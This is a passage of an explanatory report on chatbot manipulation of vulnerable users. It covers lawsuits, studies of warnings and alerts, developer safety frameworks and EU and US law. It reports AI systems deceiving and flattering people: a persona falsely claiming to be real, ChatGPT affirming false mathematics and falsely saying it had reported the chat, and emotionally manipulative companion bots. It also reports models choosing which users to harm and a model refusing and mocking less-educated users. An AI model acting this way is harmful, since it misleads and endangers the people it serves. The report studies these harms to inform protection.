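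The chatbot's claims to be real were false and gave him no reason to visit that he could examine. This was manipulation by the definition used here, whether or not anyone at Meta intended it. A human swindler could have lured him in the same way, but here nobody had to choose him as a victim, and the same persona was available to every other impaired person on the platform.

### A lawsuit over a fourteen-year-old

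Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the product was defective and unsafe for children, and that the chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship and away from his family.

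In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead, deciding only that they could succeed if the facts were as Garcia alleged. In January 2026, court filings showed that the companies had agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. The case ended without a trial, so no court ruled on whether a chatbot caused his death.

The New York Times reported that Setzer knew the character he talked to most wasn't a real person, but became attached to it anyway. If so, his case differs from Wongbandue's, because he seems to have reasoned well enough to understand that the chatbot was a machine, and that didn't protect him. His age may have mattered more because he was inexperienced, or because teenagers feel things strongly, than because he had any trouble following an argument. He had also had difficulties at school and had seen a therapist, and one case can't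 separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in his life.

Other suits are about general-purpose assistants. The Australian Psychological Society mentions one in which the family of an American high school student alleges that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025.

### Three weeks of false mathematics

The best-documented case of delusional spiralling involves an adult who kept asking whether he was deluded. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about the number pi. Over the next three weeks he talked to it for about 300 hours and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. The New York Times, which examined the full transcript, reported that he had no history of mental illness.

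Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept telling him that the discovery was real. He tried to warn the authorities. He finally put the theory to Google's Gemini chatbot, which told him that it was almost certainly false, and he stopped believing it.

Brooks checked the chatbot's claims repeatedly, so this was not cognitive surrender in the ordinary sense, but he nearly always checked by asking the chatbot itself. The mathematics was too advanced for him to judge, so he had only the chatbot's reassurance to weigh against his doubts. A mathematician would probably have seen through the claims on the first day, but an equally intelligent lawyer might not have. This suggests that the protection Brooks lacked was specialist knowledge, or the habit of asking someone else, as much as reasoning ability.

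Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran automatic classifiers on a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, and they labelled more than 85% as showing unwavering agreement. ChatGPT also told Brooks that it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do. The episode took place after OpenAI withdrew its over-agreeable update, so restoring the earlier version did not prevent such spirals.

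Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that its product had harmed him. OpenAI's legal responsibility remains unproven, but the transcript leaves little doubt about what the chatbot told him. His case is also better evidence than most that the chatbot was sustaining the belief, because he recovered as soon as a second chatbot disagreed. Someone with an independent psychotic illness would be less likely to give up a delusion for that reason.

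### The Human Line Project's tally

Brooks later joined the Human Line Project, a support group. Etienne Brisson, from Quebec, founded it after a relative had intense conversations with a chatbot and then went to hospital. The project collects accounts, mostly through a form on its website, from people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. By early 2026 it had about 300 accounts.

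A tally compiled like this can show that Brooks wasn't unique, and similar details in accounts from people who have never met can suggest how spirals develop. But it can't show how common spirals are. If one in ten people who spiral contacts the project, 300 accounts mean 3,000 cases, and if one in a thousand does, they mean 300,000. Nobody knows which is closer. People who have recovered, who speak English or French and who have relatives watching over them are probably the most likely to write in, while those who still believe what the chatbot told them have no reason to.

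Some of the accounts may also be coincidences. Population studies find that about 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 200,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would develop one each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many of them would talk to it as they became ill, and their families would later find the transcripts. So 300 accounts don't by themselves show that chatbots have made psychosis more common. A transcript in which the chatbot introduces the false idea, or talks a doubtful person back into it, is much better evidence of influence than the number of accounts.

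The tally is even less informative about reasoning ability, because the people in it haven't taken a reasoning test and there is no comparison group. If reasoning ability made no difference, about half of them would still be below average at it. Researchers could recruit people who had spiralled and equally heavy users who hadn't, and give both groups the same test. But someone who has just been through three weeks of little sleep and a psychiatric crisis may do worse on the test than they would have a month before. Scores from before the crisis, such as school or military entrance tests, would avoid that problem.

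## Tested safeguards and legal protection

Researchers have tested warnings, training and redesigned chatbots as safeguards against harmful influence. Most of these trials report only average results, but a safeguard can halve the average effect of that influence without helping the people who were easiest to mislead.

### Labels and warnings

The simplest safeguard is a label saying that AI wrote something. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written case for a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label crediting an expert AI model, some a label crediting a human policy expert, and the rest no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed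 it, but it did not significantly change how much the message persuaded them, whatever their level of education. The word "expert" may have given the AI some authority, so a plainer label might work slightly better.

Labels disclosing a commercial interest haven't worked much better. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". With an ordinary search engine, 22.4% picked a sponsored book. With a chatbot promoting those books, 61.2% did. Adding a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

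A warning about motives seems to work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans each discussed a political topic with a chatbot told to change their view. Some first read a short notice that operators can prompt chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present only one side. The notice reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (plus or minus about 11 percentage points), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue added no detectable benefit.

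This kind of warning could suit weaker reasoners, because they can discount a source that has a motive without following its argument. But they have to remember the warning and apply it while the chatbot is talking. Orchinik and Rand don't break down their results by reasoning ability or need for cognition, and their analysis excludes the roughly 12% of recruits who failed attention or bot checks.

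Warnings about flattery have been less effective. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people sought advice from a chatbot about a personal conflict. The strongest of its three labels warned that the chatbot was sycophantic and that this could harm relationships and well-being. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot and reduced their dependence on it, but did not meaningfully change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, an ideal reasoner who knew about the flattery avoided nearly all the danger, so real people seem to make much less use of that knowledge.

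A successful warning may also lead people to reject true claims. Suppose a chatbot makes 90 true claims and 10 false ones to someone who would believe them all. A warning that halves that person's acceptance of every claim prevents 5 false beliefs and 45 true ones. That could be worthwhile if the false claims are about stopping medication, but not if they are about film trivia. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, which is encouraging, but they did not test whether people became better at telling true claims from false ones.

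### Alerts and training

If an alert appears during the conversation, users don't have to remember an earlier warning. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief, for instance about managing money. About half of them saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and users could click to see the manipulative phrase and an explanation. People moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal with the alerts, compared with 15.3 without them.

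This result is impressive, but the alerts relied on information that a real product would lack. The manipulating chatbot had to choose its tactic before each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text alone, their classifier agreed with human raters hardly more often than chance, and the raters didn't agree very well with each other. The experiment therefore shows what accurate alerts might achieve. Some participants may also have reported less change because they had just read that they were being manipulated.

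*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of alerts from a working classifier, with 150 people in five groups. They planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer some of their choices. People who saw an alert at the time followed 53.7% of the steered recommendations, compared with 71.7% for people without alerts. People who also had to write a response followed 63.0%, which the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish from either figure.

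In an exploratory analysis, people who were better at telling real news from false news flagged more of the manipulative messages, but they followed the recommendations about as often as everyone else. Four-fifths of participants flagged nothing. The study had only 150 participants, so it could have missed a modest difference in how often people followed the recommendations.

People can also be trained before the conversation. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training, predicting words and choosing the replies that earn the most reward. An AI then tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or choose a particular hotel. Across 274 participants, the tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% compared with a video on the history of AI. If half of those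 who watched the video gave in, about 37% of those who took the tutorial would. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

The researchers adjusted for education but don't report whether the tutorial helped less educated people more or less than others. A tutorial that people must follow could easily help able learners most. The tutorial also made the charity appeal less successful, so it prevented some persuasion that many people would welcome. Among those who did pay, trained participants gave more to the charity and less to the AI with no cause, which suggests that they hadn't simply become suspicious of everything.

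### Making people think first

A "cognitive forcing function" is a design that interrupts automatic acceptance, for example by making users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave recommendations with explanations.

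In the ordinary version, the AI's advice appeared at once. In the forced-thinking versions, people had to answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. When the AI was wrong, people identified the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time in the ordinary version and 27% of the time in the forced-thinking versions. People with no AI identified it 49% of the time.

The researchers then split participants at the median on a four-question measure of need for cognition to see whether the design might widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. The table shows performance on questions where the AI was wrong.

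| Need for cognition | What participants got right | Ordinary advice | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| High | Ingredient to remove | 8% | 29% |
| High | Ingredient and best replacement | 2% | 11% |
| Low | Ingredient to remove | 9% | 26% |
| Low | Ingredient and best replacement | 3% | 6% |

Forced thinking helped people both high and low in need for cognition find the ingredient to remove, but it significantly improved the whole answer only for those high in it. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the benefit went mostly to the people who needed it less. They warn of an "intervention-generated inequality", in which a measure helps on average but leaves the people it was meant to help further behind.

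The worry is reasonable, but the conclusion makes the common mistake of treating a significant result in only one half as evidence that the two halves differ. The gains in complete answers were 9 points and 3 points. The published test statistics imply a standard error of about 4 points for the 6-point difference, so chance could easily produce it. For the ingredient alone, the gains were similar, at 21 and 17 points. The experiment also didn't measure reasoning ability.

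Forced thinking didn't improve either group's average accuracy over all questions, including those the AI got right. People high in need for cognition trusted and liked the forced versions less than the ordinary one, while people low in it rated them about the same. People low in need for cognition, whom the safeguard is meant to help, might therefore accept a stricter version.

Other studies give some support to the worry about inequality. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with biased AI advice. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of that advice, particularly among people low in need for cognition. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who scored one point higher in need for cognition had about half the odds of asking the AI for the answer outright while learning.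 People low in this trait therefore most often skip the thinking that forcing designs try to protect.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that people low in need for cognition pressed a button to reveal AI advice only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in it. For the first group, the button works much like having no AI, because they miss most of the good advice as well as the bad.

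That study mainly aimed to choose the type of help for each question. An algorithm learned from earlier participants when to show a recommendation, an explanation alone, a button, or nothing. In experiments with 316 and 964 people choosing exercise plans for fictional characters, the version trained for accuracy beat constant recommendations in both need-for-cognition groups. It did so mostly by withholding help when the AI was wrong, which a real system can do only as well as it can predict its mistakes. The best mix of help for accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, so information about the AI's reliability may have been more useful than information about the user's personality.

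Another approach is to prompt people to reflect on a belief they already hold. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes an experiment on people who mostly, but not completely, believed a conspiracy theory. Some talked to a chatbot that asked for their reasons and then their reservations, while others reflected without a chatbot. Both approaches weakened belief on average, but not among the most conspiracy-minded. Reflection weakened ordinary beliefs about as much, including one about the benefits of spicy food, so it seems to have produced general doubt more than better judgement.

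### What developers have promised

Users can do little about a chatbot's hidden instructions or training, so their protection depends largely on its developer. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

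There is a case for that decision, because the revised framework reserves its heaviest procedures for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and the field evidence on covert persuasion doesn't suggest anything like that. But under that framework, persuasive ability no longer triggers a formal test of whether OpenAI can safely release a model. A chatbot that badly misled a small number of impaired people probably wouldn't have reached the threshold anyway.

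In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels that call for extra safeguards. A model reaches the new level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. This is a high threshold because the influence must be systematic and the expected harm severe.

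OpenAI still has some outside obligations, because it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. Here too, the concern is mainly the manipulation of large populations and powerful decision-makers.

Commitments about everyday behaviour address individual users more directly. After withdrawing the over-agreeable GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releasing models and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out manipulation and flattery and offers a check: if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is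 influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

These measures cover children, people in crisis and users in general. An adult who is not in crisis but is bad at spotting flawed arguments benefits only from the general measures. A developer could check whether those protect such people well enough by reporting the results of its manipulation tests separately for people with low reasoning scores.

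### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU has gone beyond voluntary promises by banning certain uses of AI. The bans, in Article 5 of its AI Act, have applied since February 2, 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two of the bans concern AI's influence on people.

The first, Article 5(1)(a), covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A regulator must show that the technique had the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also have led them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must have caused, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others.

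The second, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but not a deceptive technique, so it is easier to apply to a system that takes advantage of someone's condition.

Both bans require a distortion of behaviour, so they probably don't cover someone who comes to believe that a herbal supplement can replace blood pressure tablets but keeps taking the tablets. Neither ban requires an intent to harm, though, so a company can't defend itself merely by saying that its chatbot learned the tactic in training.

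The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority. Physical, psychological and financial harm are all relevant under the guidelines, as are how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the affected people are. The guidelines also allow ordinary persuasion that is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy.

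### Would low reasoning ability count?

Weaker reasoning by itself probably doesn't bring a user under the second ban, because reasoning ability isn't among the grounds it lists. Under the guidelines, vulnerability can be cognitive, but the cognitive weakness still has to result from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

Disability is the most promising route to legal protection. The guidelines define it to include long-term intellectual and mental impairments that, together with other barriers, hinder someone's full participation in society. One of their examples is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. Dementia or an intellectual disability would normally qualify, but getting every question wrong on the Cognitive Reflection Test would not, since many people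 do that and still manage their lives well.

Age could cover a ten-year-old whose reasoning is immature, or an older person whose thinking has declined. Poverty could cover someone desperate enough for money to be tempted by a bad offer. But a healthy, employed, financially comfortable 40-year-old who reasons poorly fits none of the grounds. Being lonely wouldn't qualify this person either, because the guidelines treat loneliness as something anyone may experience.

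The first ban still protects this person, because it protects everyone. If a company told its chatbot to sell the supplement by falsely claiming that customers could stop taking their tablets, the technique would be deceptive and a stroke would be significant harm. If the chatbot just made a mistake about pharmacology, probably neither ban would apply, even though the weak reasoner would be in the same danger.

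Thongbue Wongbandue's death shows where the second ban might matter. Meta's chatbot wasn't subject to EU law in his case, but lasting cognitive difficulties after a stroke could well count as a disability, and the chatbot's invitation changed what he did. A court would still have to decide whether a persona offered to everyone had "exploited" his impairment. The Act's reference to effects suggests it could have, but the guidelines can't settle the point.

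An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, comes closer to covering poor reasoning. It protects identifiable groups of consumers who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or "credulity", if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them. A court then judges the practice by its effect on an average member of that group, not on the average consumer. This would help if a chatbot were selling something, but not if it were promoting a conspiracy theory with no commercial purpose.

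### Companion chatbot laws

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and excludes ordinary customer-service bots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must say that it is AI, and at least every three hours it must repeat this and suggest a break. The operator must also take steps to prevent the chatbot from showing these users sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Starting in July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

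For adults, the duty to disclose that the chatbot is AI applies only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. This standard gives the least protection to the people who are easiest to fool. The AI Act's disclosure rule, Article 50, has a similar exception for when a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI, though the Act says developers of systems meant for particular age groups or people with disabilities should take those characteristics into account.

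New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to remind adults as well as minors that they aren't human, at the start and then every three hours. Washington State's HB 2225, passed in 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It goes beyond reminders by restricting manipulative engagement techniques aimed at minors, such as a chatbot acting hurt when a child tries to leave. The restriction addresses the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

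Nobody has shown that a reminder every three hours reduces harm. The trials of labels give some reason to doubt that it does, since people can know what they are talking to and still be influenced. Sewell Setzer reportedly knew that his favourite character wasn't a real person. A ban on guilt-tripping is more promising because it removes the tactic instead of relying on the user to resist it.

### Should weaker reasoners get special protection?

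The first argument for special protection is that a uniform design affects users unequally. If every user gets the same long, fact-filled answer, able readers can check more of it than weak ones can. A company that knows this and profits from both groups arguably owes more care to the weaker readers. Professionals already work this way. A good doctor explains a risky treatment more carefully to a patient who is struggling to understand it, and people don't generally consider this insulting.

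Adults are entitled to make bad decisions, including adults who reason poorly. A chatbot that withheld political arguments or medical information from people it judged to be poor reasoners would be treating them as children. It would also often misjudge people. Suppose a system tries to identify the weakest tenth of reasoners, catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, it would flag 80 correctly and 180 by mistake, so more than two-thirds of the people flagged wouldn't be in the weakest tenth.

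Profiling creates a further danger because a record of who reasons badly would be very useful to anyone who wanted to exploit those people. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, models used notes about users to choose which ones to give harmful replies. Labels can also worsen service without anyone intending harm. Claude 3 Opus refused more questions from users described as less educated and sometimes mocked them. Age checks are easier to justify because the law already treats children differently and users can prove their age with a document, while no comparable document exists for reasoning ability. OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages in January 2026 and lets adults mistaken for minors verify their age.

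Too much protection could also block helpful persuasion. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, and people with weaker reasoning who hold dangerous beliefs may benefit the most. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* presents guided reflection as a gentler alternative, because the chatbot adds no facts and leaves people to examine their own beliefs. Yet the chatbot's questions could also undermine a true belief, and they had no effect on the most committed believers, whom such efforts most need to reach.

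Many useful safeguards can protect users with weaker reasoning without profiling them. Developers can tell a chatbot to use only true claims, as Costello and colleagues did, or to withhold a recommendation when it is unsure, without knowing anything about the user. A ban on deceptive sales tactics should help people who can't see through them without burdening anyone else. Simpler explanations could be available to everyone at the press of a button, although the evidence on optional advice suggests that people who dislike effort may not press it.

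Adults could also choose stricter settings for themselves, as some gamblers ask casinos to turn them away. This respects their autonomy and requires no secret assessment, but it would work least well for people who don't suspect they are easily led. A family member might notice the problem first, as Wongbandue's wife did, but giving relatives the power to restrict an adult's chatbot would require much stronger grounds than a low score on a reasoning test.
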